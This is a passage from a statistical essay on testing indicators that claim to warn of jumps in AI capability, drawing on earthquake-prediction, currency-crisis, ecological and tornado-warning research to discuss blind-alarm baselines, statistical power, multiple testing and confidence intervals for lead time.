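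The invented indicator covers 40% of the record and misses 20% of the jumps, so it lies 40 percentage points below the line. Molchan and Romashkova call this vertical distance H and interpret it as the share of events predicted by something other than chance. The indicator caught 80% of the jumps and blind alarms would have caught 40%, so its apparent contribution is the remaining 40%.

With few events, an indicator can land well below the line by luck. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, therefore test points on the diagram with the same binomial calculation as above. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) writes out the condition for h hits among N events at coverage τ:

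Σ C(N, k) τ^k (1 − τ)^(N − k) ≤ 0.05, summed from k = h to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of N. For five jumps, the condition gives the maximum coverage at which each score is still significant.

| Jumps signalled | Greatest alarm coverage allowed | In months out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 65 |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 41 |
| 3 of 5 | 19% | 22 |
| 2 of 5 | 7.6% | 9 |
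| 1 of 5 | 1.0% | 1 |

The invented indicator signalled four jumps, so to pass, its alarms could cover at most 41 months. They covered 48. With two fewer false alarms, they would have covered 36 months and the indicator would have passed. Mistakenly ending each alarm at its jump also lowers the calculated coverage to 36 months, the same reduction as removing half the false alarms.

H is the hit rate minus coverage. Forecasters also report the *probability gain*, which is the hit rate divided by coverage. For the invented indicator, it is 0.8/0.4 = 2. *ANADEF* (2026), which tests a new earthquake alarm, warns that this ratio can become extremely large in small samples when coverage is close to zero. Suppose an indicator raised a single one-month alarm in ten years, and one of the five jumps happened to come in that month. Its gain would be 24 even though it missed the other four jumps. If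 the jump had come a month later, the gain would have been zero. H varies less, at 0.19 in the first case and −0.01 in the second.

Varying an indicator's threshold traces a path across the diagram. Raising the invented indicator's threshold, as in the earlier example, leaves three alarms that cover 18 months and catch two jumps. This result is also not significant, because two hits would be significant only if the alarms covered at most nine months. Zechar and Jordan summarise the whole path with the *area skill score*, the share of the diagram that lies above it. Perfect skill scores 1, and a random alarm scores 1/2 on average. Joining the invented indicator's two points to the corners with straight lines gives a score of 0.72. The score doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it is still based on the same five jumps.

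### Blind alarms can be too easy to beat

Zechar and Jordan tried their method on a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes. They used a simple map of where earthquakes had happened before as the standard of comparison, rather than a uniform random alarm. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the US national hazard map did significantly better than the map of past earthquakes.

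The choice of standard matters because earthquakes are more common in some places than in others, so anyone can score hits by raising alarms where they are common. Molchan and Romashkova show that blind alarms are sure to fall on the diagonal only if coverage is weighted by the expected rate of events. The same problem arises for AI indicators if jumps are more likely in some periods than in others. Suppose jumps in the invented record were twice as likely in the second half as in the first, and six of the eight alarms came in the second half. The alarms would cover 20% of the first five years and 60% of the last five. Weighted by where jumps were likely, coverage would be 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 60%, or 47%. The chance that a blind alarm catches four or more jumps would rise from 0.087 to 0.15.

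The candidate jumps in AI came in 2012, 2016, 2020, 2024 and 2026. The rate may be rising, but five dates are too few to establish that, let alone to estimate the weights. Seismologists estimate the rate of great earthquakes from the much larger number of small ones, which works if large and small earthquakes occur in the same proportion everywhere. Molchan and Romashkova doubt that assumption, and their estimates of M8's coverage range from 30% to 41% depending on the data and assumptions. For an indicator with four hits in five, raising coverage from 30% to 41% would raise the probability of doing at least that well by chance from 0.03 to 0.09.

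Zechar and Zhuang account for changes in the jump rate by treating each alarm as a bet at fair odds. If a blind alarm of the same length would succeed with probability p, a success wins (1 − p)/p credits and a false alarm loses one. In the invented record, p is one in four for a six-month alarm, so each success wins three credits. With four successes and four false alarms, the indicator gains eight credits overall. Eight blind alarms would do at least as well about 11% of the time. If jumps became more frequent, p would rise and later successes would win fewer credits.

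Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, object more broadly to tests against randomness. They tested a deliberately trivial rule that follows every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more with a prediction of another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. Applied to the worldwide catalogue for 2000 to 2004, the rule predicted only about 5% of earthquakes. It still beat chance (p < 0.001), because real earthquakes cluster and those in the random comparison catalogues did not. Luen and Stark conclude that a prediction method should have to beat a simple rule like this one, much as a weather forecaster should have to beat the rule that tomorrow will be like today.

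For AI, a natural simple rule is to raise a six-month alarm after every jump. In the invented record, it would catch almost no jumps, because they are at least six months apart. It might do better in the real record, since only three months separated o1 from the o3 preview. A benchmark-based indicator that stays high after a jump may amount to this rule without its proponents noticing.

### How many jumps a real test needs

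*Statistical power* is the probability that a useful indicator passes the test. Suppose alarms cover 40% of the record and the test allows a blind alarm at most a 5% chance of passing. With five jumps, an indicator must then hit all five to pass. An indicator with a true hit rate of 80% has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of hitting all five. It would fail about two times out of three, so the invented indicator's failure is weak evidence that it is useless.

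| Jumps | Hits needed to pass | Chance that a blind alarm passes | Power if the true hit rate is 80% | Power if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0% | 33% | 8% |
| 6 | 5 | 4.1% | 66% | 23% |
| 7 | 6 | 1.9% | 58% | 16% |
| 8 | 6 | 4.98% | 80% | 32% |
| 9 | 7 | 2.5% | 74% | 23% |
| 10 | 8 | 1.2% | 68% | 17% |
| 11 | 8 | 2.9% | 84% | 30% |

Eight jumps give about 80% power, the level researchers usually aim for. But power falls when a seventh jump is added to the first six, and again with the ninth and tenth, because hits come in whole numbers. With six jumps, the indicator is allowed one miss. With seven it is still allowed only one, because a blind alarm would get five or more hits out of seven almost 10% of the time. The seventh jump therefore adds a chance to miss without raising the number of misses allowed. With eight jumps, a second miss is allowed and power recovers. *Locally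 correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) traces the saw-tooth pattern in the accuracy of confidence intervals to the same cause.

A scorer has to fix the number of jumps before testing. Testing after every new jump and stopping at the first pass would give a blind alarm several chances to pass by luck, and its overall chance of passing could exceed 5%.

Weaker indicators need far more data. For a true hit rate of 60%, the normal approximation gives the number of jumps needed for 80% power as

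n = [(1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.4)]² ≈ 37

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on blind alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator is the gap between the indicator's hit rate and the blind alarm's. The whole expression is squared, so halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of jumps needed. The five candidate jumps in AI took fourteen years, so 37 jumps would take about a century at that pace.

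Reducing alarm coverage raises statistical power faster than waiting for more jumps. If alarms covered 20% of the record, four hits in five would be statistically significant, and an indicator with a true hit rate of 80% would have 74% power from five jumps. M8 had a companion algorithm, MSc, that shrank its alarm areas. According to Kossobokov and colleagues, the two together still predicted four of the five great earthquakes with 18% coverage, a result that alarms placed at random would match 0.4% of the time.

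Shortening the alarms helps only if jumps tend to follow soon after an alarm. If the invented indicator's alarms lasted three months instead of six, coverage would halve to 20%, but the indicator would lose its two hits with lead times of four and five months. That would leave two hits in five jumps, and at 20% coverage chance alone would produce at least that many 26% of the time.

Low power also inflates the hit rates of the indicators that pass. At 40% coverage, any indicator that passes on five jumps has an observed hit rate of 100%, even if its true rate is 80% or 60%, so its later record will probably look worse. In Molchan and Romashkova's list of earthquakes up to magnitude 8.7, M8 predicted all four from 1992 to 1997 but only 7 of the 17 from 1998 to 2009. At their estimate of about 32% coverage, a blind alarm would predict at least 7 of 17 roughly 30% of the time.

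M8's supporters read the long record more favourably. Kossobokov (2016), in *Global testing of earthquake prediction algorithms*, credits it with predicting 15 of 23 great earthquakes since 1992 at less than 30% coverage, a result that chance would produce less than 0.05% of the time. Molchan and Romashkova, counting up to 2009, found that it predicted 11 of 21, with a chance probability of 4.7%. The periods differ, but such a large gap after more than 20 events shows how much the result can depend on which events the scorer counts and how they measure coverage.

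### Why daily data would not help

Measuring an indicator more often does little to make up for a shortage of jumps. Switching from monthly to daily measurements over ten years raises the number of readings from 120 to about 3,650, but nearly all of the extra readings come from times when no jump occurred.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, simulated a quantity that averaged 0.2 when an event occurred and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and tested whether it was related to the events. When half of the observations were events, enlarging the sample from 200 to 2,000 brought the test's power close to 100%. When they held the number of events at 100 and added only non-events, the power levelled off well below that. They also proved that when events are rare, the precision of a broad class of tests improves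 at a rate that depends only on the number of events.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a scorer compares the indicator's average just before jumps with its average at other times. If the readings are independent and the indicator has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/number of jumps + 1/number of other readings)

With five jumps and 115 other months, this is 0.457. With five jumps and 3,645 other days, it is 0.448, an improvement of about 2%. Even infinitely many readings without jumps would leave it at √(1/5), or 0.447. Five more jumps would cut it to about 0.33 with monthly data. Real daily readings would help even less, because an indicator's value usually changes little from one day to the next.

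The same goes for treating each of the 30 months before the five jumps as a separate event. The six months before a jump are one episode and provide one observation, which is whether the indicator was rising. Dividing the record more finely doesn't affect the blind-alarm test, since 48 months out of 120 are still 40% of the record.

Huang and colleagues also conclude from their result that an analyst can discard most of the non-events and lose almost no power. In the example above, keeping only 25 of the 115 quiet months raises the standard error from 0.457 to 0.490. Someone with a limited budget for reconstructing old data should therefore spend it on the months around possible jumps and a modest random sample of quiet ones.

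### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian statistician would object that a pass-or-fail test discards information. Four hits in five and no hits in five both fail the 5% test, although four hits are much stronger evidence that the indicator is useful. The alternative is to compare the probability of the record under two hypotheses. If the true hit rate is 80%, the probability of exactly four hits in five is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.41. For a blind alarm with 40% coverage, it is 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or 0.077. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *Bayes factor*, is about 5 to 1 in favour of the useful indicator.

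A scorer can calculate the factor one jump at a time. Each hit doubles it, because the indicator catches 80% of jumps and the blind alarm 40%. Each miss divides it by three, because the indicator misses 20% of jumps and the blind alarm 60%. Four hits and one miss give 2⁴/3, or 5.3. A sixth jump would raise the factor to 10.7 if an alarm preceded the jump and lower it to 1.8 if not. Unlike power, the factor has no saw-tooth, and the scorer doesn't have to fix the number of jumps in advance.

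The 5 to 1 figure is nevertheless generous, because it assumes that a useful indicator has a hit rate of exactly 80%, the rate observed. That value fits the record best, so any other single value would give a smaller factor. If useful indicators had a hit rate of 60%, the factor would be 3.4. If every hit rate between 40% and 100% were equally likely, it would be 3.5. Whoever computes the factor should therefore state what counts as useful before seeing the score.

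The calculation also assumes that blind alarms have a 40% chance per jump, that the five jumps are separate events, and that nobody picked this indicator out of many because of its score. If any of these assumptions is false, the 5 to 1 figure is wrong and the blind-alarm test is invalid.

A Bayes factor measures how much the record should change the odds that an indicator is useful, but the starting odds have to come from elsewhere. Here the factor is 5.3, so someone who initially thought the indicator was as likely to be useful as not should now give it an 84% chance. Someone who thought only one proposed indicator in ten is useful should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 5.3 to 9, or 37%. A perfect five out of five would have given a factor of 32 and raised the second person's estimate to 78%.

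## What happens when the indicator is chosen after the jumps are known?

A single blind alarm that covers 40% of the record has a one-in-eleven chance of catching at least four of the five invented jumps. That figure holds only if the researcher chose the indicator, its threshold and its warning window without knowing when the jumps came. Usually the researcher knows the dates from the start and can try several indicators and keep the best, adjust the threshold and window until the alarms fit, or study only the stretches of history that ended in a jump. Each of these practices makes an indicator with no skill look better than it is.

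### Choosing among indicators

Suppose a researcher tries 20 blind indicators on the invented record, each with alarms covering 40% of it. Each indicator has a 0.913 probability of getting fewer than four hits. If the 20 are independent, the probability that they all get fewer than four is 0.913²⁰, or 0.16, so the chance that at least one gets four or more is 84%.

| Blind candidates tried | At least one scores 4 of 5 or better | At least one scores 5 of 5 |
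|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 84% | 19% |
| 50 | 99% | 40% |

The best of 20 blind candidates catches four of the five jumps on average, so a search through 20 useless candidates would typically match the invented indicator's score.

Matters improve only a little if one of the 20 indicators is useful, with a true hit rate of 80%. It scores four or more in 74% of searches, but an average of 1.65 of the other 19 also do so by chance. Over many searches, the useful indicator would make up only about 31% of the high scorers.

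Real candidates are rarely independent, because many draw on the same benchmarks. If the 20 candidates were five different ideas in four near-identical versions each, the chance of at least one score of four or better would fall from 84% to 37%, and the chance of a perfect score from 19% to 5%. If all 20 were copies of one another, the figures would be those for a single blind alarm. Correlation doesn't change the average number of lucky candidates, which stays at 1.7. Lucky scores therefore occur less often but in several candidates at once, and a researcher could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

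### Choosing the threshold and the window

A researcher with only one indicator can still try many thresholds. With five jumps, the highest coverage that passes the 5% test depends on how many jumps the indicator catches, from 55% if it catches all five down to 1% if it catches one. At each of these five limits, a useless indicator has a 5% chance of passing. Someone who tries every threshold and reports the best result gets all five chances, which total about 17% rather than 25% because they overlap. If a researcher does this with 20 independent useless indicators, the chance that at least one passes is 97%, compared with 19% when coverage stays fixed at 40%.

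The choice of window length adds more freedom. In the earlier near-miss example, the missed jump came seven months after a false alarm. Lengthening the window from six months to seven lowers the chance that a blind alarm would do as well from 8.7% to 2.2%, which changes the indicator's result from a failure to a clear pass.

Ecologists who look for warnings of ecosystem collapse have even more settings to adjust. According to Boettiger and colleagues, the performance of one common warning statistic depends on how the analyst aggregates the data, removes the trend, filters the signal and sets the length of the sliding window. They note that researchers can tune these settings with enough past data, but that many ecological datasets are too small. Five capability jumps are certainly too few to tune the settings of an AI warning indicator in this way.

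### Choosing which histories to examine

Studying the months before known jumps can give a misleading picture of what precedes a jump. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* by simulating a population that could be stable in either a healthy or a collapsed state. Conditions never changed, so nothing was deteriorating, but random fluctuations caused some runs to collapse. They kept only those runs and analysed them as if they were historical collapses.

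For each collapsed run, Boettiger and Hastings calculated the population's variance and its autocorrelation, meaning how closely each reading resembled the one before, over a sliding window half as long as the series. Ecologists read a rise in either measure as a sign that a system is losing its ability to recover. Boettiger and Hastings summarised each trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure rises throughout and −1 if it falls throughout. Many collapsed runs had rising trends, and τ was higher in the collapsed runs than in the full set. They presented the results as histograms, without a percentage, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate that could be applied to other fields.

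The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, where a prosecutor treats the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a matching person is innocent. Here the mistake is to treat the share of collapses preceded by a warning sign as the share of warning signs followed by a collapse.

The signs appear because a population held near a stable level can reach a distant one only through a quick run of steps in the same direction. If L is the distance and σ the strength of the noise, the wait for such a run grows as exp(L²/σ²), while its duration grows only as log(L/σ). The run raises the autocorrelation, and reaching an unusual level raises the variance.

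The bias appears only if readings are frequent enough to catch the excursion. *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (Boettiger, 2012) describes a pilot simulation in which 129 of 1,000 stable populations collapsed by chance. Variance rose in some of them, but no more often than in the survivors, because the fatal excursion happened between one reading and the next.

The ecologist J. M. Drake drew a more hopeful conclusion from the main study. If chance collapses tend to have these signs before them, perhaps the signs could forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a simulation of a quantity that has only one stable state, at zero:

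dX = −αX dt + σ dB

The first term pulls X back towards zero and the second adds random noise. They kept the runs in which X fell to −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from its usual level, and found the same rising trends, even though this system has no second state to collapse into. These trends come before any large excursion, whether or not it leads to a lasting change. Any warning the trends give is as brief as the excursion.

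AI capability doesn't hover around a stable level, so we can't use these simulations to estimate the size of the bias for an AI indicator. But a similar effect can bias an indicator computed from the same benchmark that defines the jump. When we pick stretches that end in an unusually high score, we also pick stretches in which scores happened to be climbing.

Boettiger began the work because he suspected that some published examples were of this kind. In *prosecutors fallacy* (2012), he recalls telling Hastings that well-known climate shifts from historical records might have been chance events, selected because they were sudden. Boettiger and colleagues report that Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined one such set, 25 abrupt climate changes from the last glacial period, and attributed them to chance because they found no sign that recovery had slowed beforehand, but that a later analysis disagreed.

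The remedy is to score quiet periods by the same rules as the periods before jumps. In the invented record, an alarm began in the six months before four of the five jumps. The 90 quiet months equal 15 six-month stretches, and false alarms began in no more than four of them. If alarms had begun in 12 of the 15, a researcher who looked only at the months before jumps would have seen the same four successes.

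Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never go through a critical transition. An AI measure that rises nearly all the time, such as spending on computing power, would likewise give a warning whether or not a jump followed. Quiet periods should also come from AI fields where no jump happened, because a researcher who reconstructs the history of Go because of AlphaGo has chosen a field already known to have had a jump.

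### Currency-crisis models meet the Asian crisis

Before a wave of currency crises struck Asia in 1997, economists had proposed several models for predicting such crises. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) examines how well three of these models, used in late 1996, would have predicted the Asian crises.

The signals approach of Kaminsky and colleagues was the most successful. They had searched 15 candidate indicators and tuned each threshold on the crises they were studying. Twelve indicators looked informative, but only eight did when Berg and Pattillo reran the calculation for the same countries and years. Stock prices, originally the third-best indicator, went from a ratio of 0.47 to 1.81, which is worse than useless. Revised data and differences in crisis dates probably explain much of the change, since the rerun failed to match 14 of the original 76 crises,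 but an indicator that depends so heavily on such details was never well established.

For the test, Berg and Pattillo used 23 countries and combined the informative indicators into an estimated probability of a crisis within 24 months. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995 and applied them to the following 20 months. They counted an estimated probability above 25% as an alarm.

| | Data used to build the model | New data |
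|---|---|---|
| Country-months under alarm | 20% | 18% |
| Pre-crisis country-months under alarm | 41% | 25% |
| Alarms that were false | 63% | 63% |
| Country-months followed by a crisis | 18% | 27% |
| Hit rate minus coverage | 21 points | 7 points |

The model lost much of its skill even though its share of false alarms did not change. Crises were more common in the new period, so random alarms would have been false only 73% of the time, compared with 82% in the old data. The model's advantage over random alarms fell from 19 percentage points to 10, and its hit rate minus coverage fell by about two thirds.

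Berg and Pattillo found that the model still did significantly better than guesswork. But their test treated each of the 460 new country-months as a separate observation, even though many preceded the same crisis, so it probably overstates the evidence. The individual forecasts were not reassuring. Throughout 1996, the model's estimated risk was below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia but consistently above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which were not yet classed as crisis countries.

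Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model did much worse. Its seven coefficients were fitted to 20 countries after Mexico's 1994 crisis, and it explained 69% of the variation in how hard that crisis hit them. Berg and Pattillo tried several versions on the 1997 crisis, and the best explained 5% of the variation in the countries' rankings. The third model, by Frankel and Rose, explained 11%, which was not statistically significant.

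Such declines can have causes other than choosing a model to fit known crises. *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, a Bank of England working paper, also reports that accuracy deteriorates on new data, and lists changes in the structure of economies, unclear definitions of a crisis and data revisions among the possible causes. All of these could affect AI indicators too. A lower score on new jumps therefore doesn't prove that the original score was luck, though it makes the indicator less useful whatever the cause.

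### Correcting for the number of candidates

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for trying many candidates, divides the 5% limit by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 0.25%. A blind alarm with 40% coverage has a 1.02% chance of a perfect score on five jumps, so even a perfect score fails and the test has no power. Five candidates are already too many, because the limit is then 1%.

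An indicator needs fewer hits to pass if its alarms cover less of the record. With 20 candidates, five hits out of five would pass if the alarms covered at most 30% of the record, and four out of five would pass if they covered at most 15%, or 18 months. If coverage stays at 40%, an indicator with a true hit rate of 80% needs 20 jumps for 80% power, compared with eight if it were the only candidate.

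Bonferroni's correction is too strict when candidates resemble one another. A researcher can allow for this by keeping the alarms fixed, placing the five jumps at random thousands of times, and recording the best score among the candidates each time. The best candidate's score on the actual jumps has to beat 95% of those recorded scores. If 20 candidates were variations on four distinct ideas, a perfect score would have a 4.0% chance of arising by luck and would pass. With five distinct ideas, the chance would be 5.02% and the score would narrowly fail.

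Resampling like this has worked in economics. El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013) developed such tests in *Predicting financial crises* because the signals approach "cannot distinguish between randomly achieved in-sample fit and true predictive power". The indicators they found significant on the original data usually did about as well on new data, which suggests that a proper test can weed out many indicators that fit only by luck. But currency-crisis researchers have dozens of crises to resample, and resampling cannot add to the five jumps.

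Every version of the correction also depends on counting all the candidate indicators, including those a researcher plotted once and abandoned and those other researchers tried but never published.

### Leaving out one jump at a time

In *leave-one-jump-out scoring*, the researcher sets aside one jump and the months around it, chooses the best indicator, threshold and window using the other four jumps, and checks whether the chosen rule signalled the jump set aside. The researcher repeats this for each of the five jumps. With 20 blind candidates, this lowers the expected hit rate from 80% to 40%, the correct rate for a blind alarm.

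The drawback is that each choice now rests on four jumps. Suppose one of the 20 candidates is useful, with a true hit rate of 80%, and the researcher breaks ties at random. The researcher will then pick that candidate in only about 40% of rounds, which gives an expected score of about 56%. With five jumps, that is hard to distinguish from the 40% expected when none of the candidates is useful.

The five rounds also share most of their data, so a blind candidate that happened to precede all five jumps will often win every round and get a perfect score again. With 20 blind candidates, a perfect leave-one-out score occurs by luck roughly 9% of the time, compared with 1% for a single blind alarm. The usual binomial test would therefore be far too lenient. Even a perfect score would fail a correct test, so this method has no more power here than the Bonferroni correction.

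A researcher who leaves a jump out of the fitting data still knows about it, and that knowledge can influence the choice of indicator. Tornell revised the Sachs, Tornell and Velasco model after the Asian crisis, fitted the new version to the 1994 data alone, and got good forecasts for 1997. But he had designed the revision knowing what happened in 1997. Berg and Pattillo cite a later study by Bussière and Mulder, which found that the revised model predicted the 1998 crises poorly.

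A stricter variant uses only earlier jumps to choose the rule, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. If the first two jumps are used to choose the rule, three remain for scoring. At 40% coverage, a blind alarm catches all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so again even a perfect score cannot pass.

### Writing the rule down before the next jump

A researcher can avoid this problem by publishing one complete rule and scoring it only on jumps that happen afterward. The researcher then doesn't have to correct for earlier searching, however many candidates they tried. But the five old jumps no longer count as evidence. They can only help to choose the rule, and they do that poorly. If one indicator among 20 candidates is useful, it gets the best score on five jumps about 48% of the time.

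The new test also counts only new jumps. At 40% coverage, the rule can't pass before the fourth new jump, and it needs eight for 80% power. Eight jumps would take about 22 years at the pace of the candidate jumps in AI since 2012. The chance of having registered the right indicator is 48%, so the whole procedure has a power of about 38%.

A rule with less alarm time could be tested sooner. If alarms cover 20% of the time and the hit rate is still 80%, a test that requires the rule to catch at least three of four new jumps has 82% power. The researcher could also register the best three candidates and hold each to a false-positive limit of 1.7%. This makes it more likely that the useful one is included, but harder for it to pass.

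The written rule has to specify the data source, the threshold, the window, and what counts as a jump, including which series is measured and how large the change must be. It should also state how many jumps the researcher will wait for before judging the result. Registering only the alarm would invite disputes like those over Reverse Tracing of Precursors, an earthquake prediction algorithm.

Whoever keeps the register has to publish the failures along with the successes. If 20 researchers each registered one blind rule with 40% coverage, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one of them had a perfect record after five new jumps.

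## How can a confidence interval be put on lead time?

The invented indicator gave one, two, four and five months' notice of the four jumps it signalled, an average of three months. Four values are too few to estimate an average precisely. The average also depends on choices unrelated to the indicator's quality, such as how long an alarm remains active and how the scorer treats the jump that had no alarm.

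### Starting the clock

Lead time is the time from an alarm to a later jump, while *detection delay* is the time from the start of a jump until a method detects it. If progress speeds up in January and a method raises its alarm in April, the method has a detection delay of three months and has given no lead time. Stuetzle and colleagues count a success when an alarm comes within a set time after an event starts. Someone scoring warnings would count the same alarm as false and the event as missed, so a good hit rate for detection is not evidence of a good hit rate for warning, or the reverse.

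*Wastewater pandemic preparedness* cites estimates that the virus that causes COVID-19 appears in wastewater 2 to 14 days before it appears in case reports, but notes that "lead time" is also ill-defined in this field. Some researchers apply the term to detecting whether a disease is present at all, others to estimating how much of it there is or how fast that is changing.

An alarm is also useful only once someone can see it. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* covers six facilities, where results typically arrived 24 to 72 hours after sampling. Friday's samples took a median of 74 hours because the laboratory staff didn't work at weekends. At the two facilities with the most cases, the wastewater signal preceded clinical tests by one to seven days. A one-day lead counted from sampling would have run out before the results arrived.

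The *usable lead time* is the lead time minus this publishing delay. If the invented indicator's data take six weeks to appear, its leads of 1, 2, 4 and 5 months shrink to −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5 months. The first alarm then becomes public two weeks after its jump, so the hit rate for an outsider drops from 80% to 60%. A laboratory that runs the tests itself sees the data at once and keeps all four hits. The blind alarms need the same adjustment. Each now gives 4.5 usable months instead of six, which lowers their coverage from 40% to 30%.

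The calculations below treat 1, 2, 4 and 5 months as usable leads, with any publishing delay already subtracted.

### Intervals for four lead times

The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean is the *t interval*. For the four leads it is

3 ± 3.182 × 1.826/√4

or 0.1 to 5.9 months. The 1.826 is the standard deviation of the four leads. The 3.182 comes from the t distribution and replaces the familiar 1.96, because four values give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. With a six-month window, every successful alarm has a lead between zero and six months by definition, so the interval excludes only about 3% of what was possible before anyone collected data.

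The t interval also assumes that leads roughly follow a bell curve, but an interval for the median doesn't need that assumption. The range from the smallest lead to the largest misses the true median only if all four leads fall on the same side of it. Each lead has an even chance of falling on either side, so the probability of a miss is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. The range from one to five months is therefore an 87.5% confidence interval for the median.

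Penn State's *For A Median*, a page of course notes, does the same calculation for five values and gets about 94%. Six values give 96.9%, so this method needs at least six hits to reach 95%. An indicator with an 80% hit rate would need seven or eight jumps to get six hits, which would take about 21 years at the pace of the candidate jumps in AI since 2012. Going back to the t distribution would not solve this problem. *Median Confidence Regions in a Nonparametric Model* (2018) advises against t-based intervals for the median when the distribution's shape is unknown, because they can contain the median less often than claimed.

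Someone who only worries about too little warning can use just the lower end of the range. The smallest lead exceeds the true median only if all four leads do, which happens 6.25% of the time, so we can say with about 94% confidence that the median lead is at least one month. The scorer has to choose between the one-sided and two-sided statements before seeing the leads. Penn State likewise warns against choosing an interval afterwards.

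Neither interval predicts the lead time for the next jump. If the next successful alarm behaves like the first four, its lead time is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the five. It therefore has a 20% chance of being shorter than one month, a 20% chance of being longer than five months, and a 60% chance of falling within the observed range. The indicator might also miss the next jump. With a hit rate of 80%, the chance of getting a warning between one and five months ahead is 48%.

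### Why a bootstrap is unreliable here

Analysts who don't want to assume a bell curve often use a *bootstrap*. A computer draws four values at random from the four observed leads, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. Four leads allow only 4⁴ = 256 draws, so we can list them all. The interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 months, about half the width of the t interval.

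The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it treats the four observed leads as the whole population, and four values tend to lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(3/4), from 0.91 to 0.79 months. The simple bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation, which the t interval does by multiplying the standard error by 3.182 instead of 1.96. If leads followed a normal distribution, intervals this narrow would contain the true mean only about 80% of the time.

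*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains both problems and suggests that for the smallest samples it may be better to assume a shape for the distribution than to bootstrap. More resamples would not help, because even a million would contain only the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the next lead could easily be two weeks.

Hit rates have the same problem. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 observations and a true proportion of 80% or more, the basic bootstrap interval was erratic and routinely contained the true value less than 95% of the time. If an indicator caught five jumps out of five, every resample would also be perfect, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The paper's preferred fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling.

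### The window shapes the answer

If a blind alarm stays on for six months and a jump happens to arrive in that time, the jump is equally likely to come at any point in the six months. The expected lead is therefore three months, the same as the invented indicator's average. If alarms stayed on for a year, blind alarms that happened to be on when a jump arrived would give six months' notice on average, so a proponent could report a longer lead without improving the indicator.

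An average lead has to exceed half the window to count as evidence, because random alarms that happen to hit would lead by half the window on average. With four hits and a six-month window, the average would have to be at least 4.4 months for such alarms to match it less than 5% of the time.

A good indicator need not have long leads, though. If its alarms always came two and a half to three and a half months before a jump, its average lead would also be three months, but its users would know when to expect the jump. The spread of the leads can therefore show skill that the average doesn't. Lucky blind alarms have leads with a standard deviation of 1.7 months, and the invented indicator's is 1.8, so its timing is no more regular than luck would produce. Any evidence for this indicator must come from how many jumps it caught.

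The window also cuts off long leads. If an indicator usually moved eight months before a jump, a scorer using a six-month window would record false alarms and missed jumps. An indicator that stayed above its threshold for all eight months would do better, but because a new alarm begins after six months, the second alarm would get a lead of only two months, although users had been on alert for eight.

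US tornado warnings show the effect of a shorter window. In 2012 the default length of a warning fell from 45 minutes to 30. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), which covers warnings issued from 1986 to 2016, reports that the average lead for tornadoes warned before touchdown was 18.8 minutes through 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012. Forecasters also seem to have started requiring more evidence before warning, to reduce false alarms, so the shorter window is probably not the only cause of the drop. But the paper found little change in forecasters' overall skill at telling tornadoes from other storms.

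### The missed jump

The three-month average leaves out the jump that no alarm preceded, which makes the indicator look better than it is. This effect is larger for a more selective indicator. When the scorer raised the threshold in the earlier example, the indicator missed three of the five jumps, but its average lead rose from 3 months to 4.5 because only the hits with leads of four and five months remained.

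Scoring each missed jump as zero reverses the ranking.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps signalled | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean lead, missed jumps left out | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Mean lead, missed jumps scored as zero | 2.4 months | 1.8 months |

With the zero included, the t interval for the lower threshold runs from −0.2 to 5.0 months. Leads can't be negative under this scoring, so the interval's lower end shows that a bell curve is a poor fit for a few leads and a zero.

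Under the county-based rules in the US National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009), a tornado gets a lead time of zero if it had no warning or if the warning came after it formed. The average lead time includes these zeros. The agency also computes the percentage of events with a lead time above zero. Stumpf gives unwarned events no lead time rather than zero.

Brooks and Correia point out that an average with zeros is the product of two other numbers:

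mean lead with zeros = share of events warned in advance × mean lead of those events

For the invented indicator, this average is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 months. Blind alarms with the same coverage would average 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months. The indicator's average is twice as high only because it caught twice as many jumps, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that its alarms came earlier.

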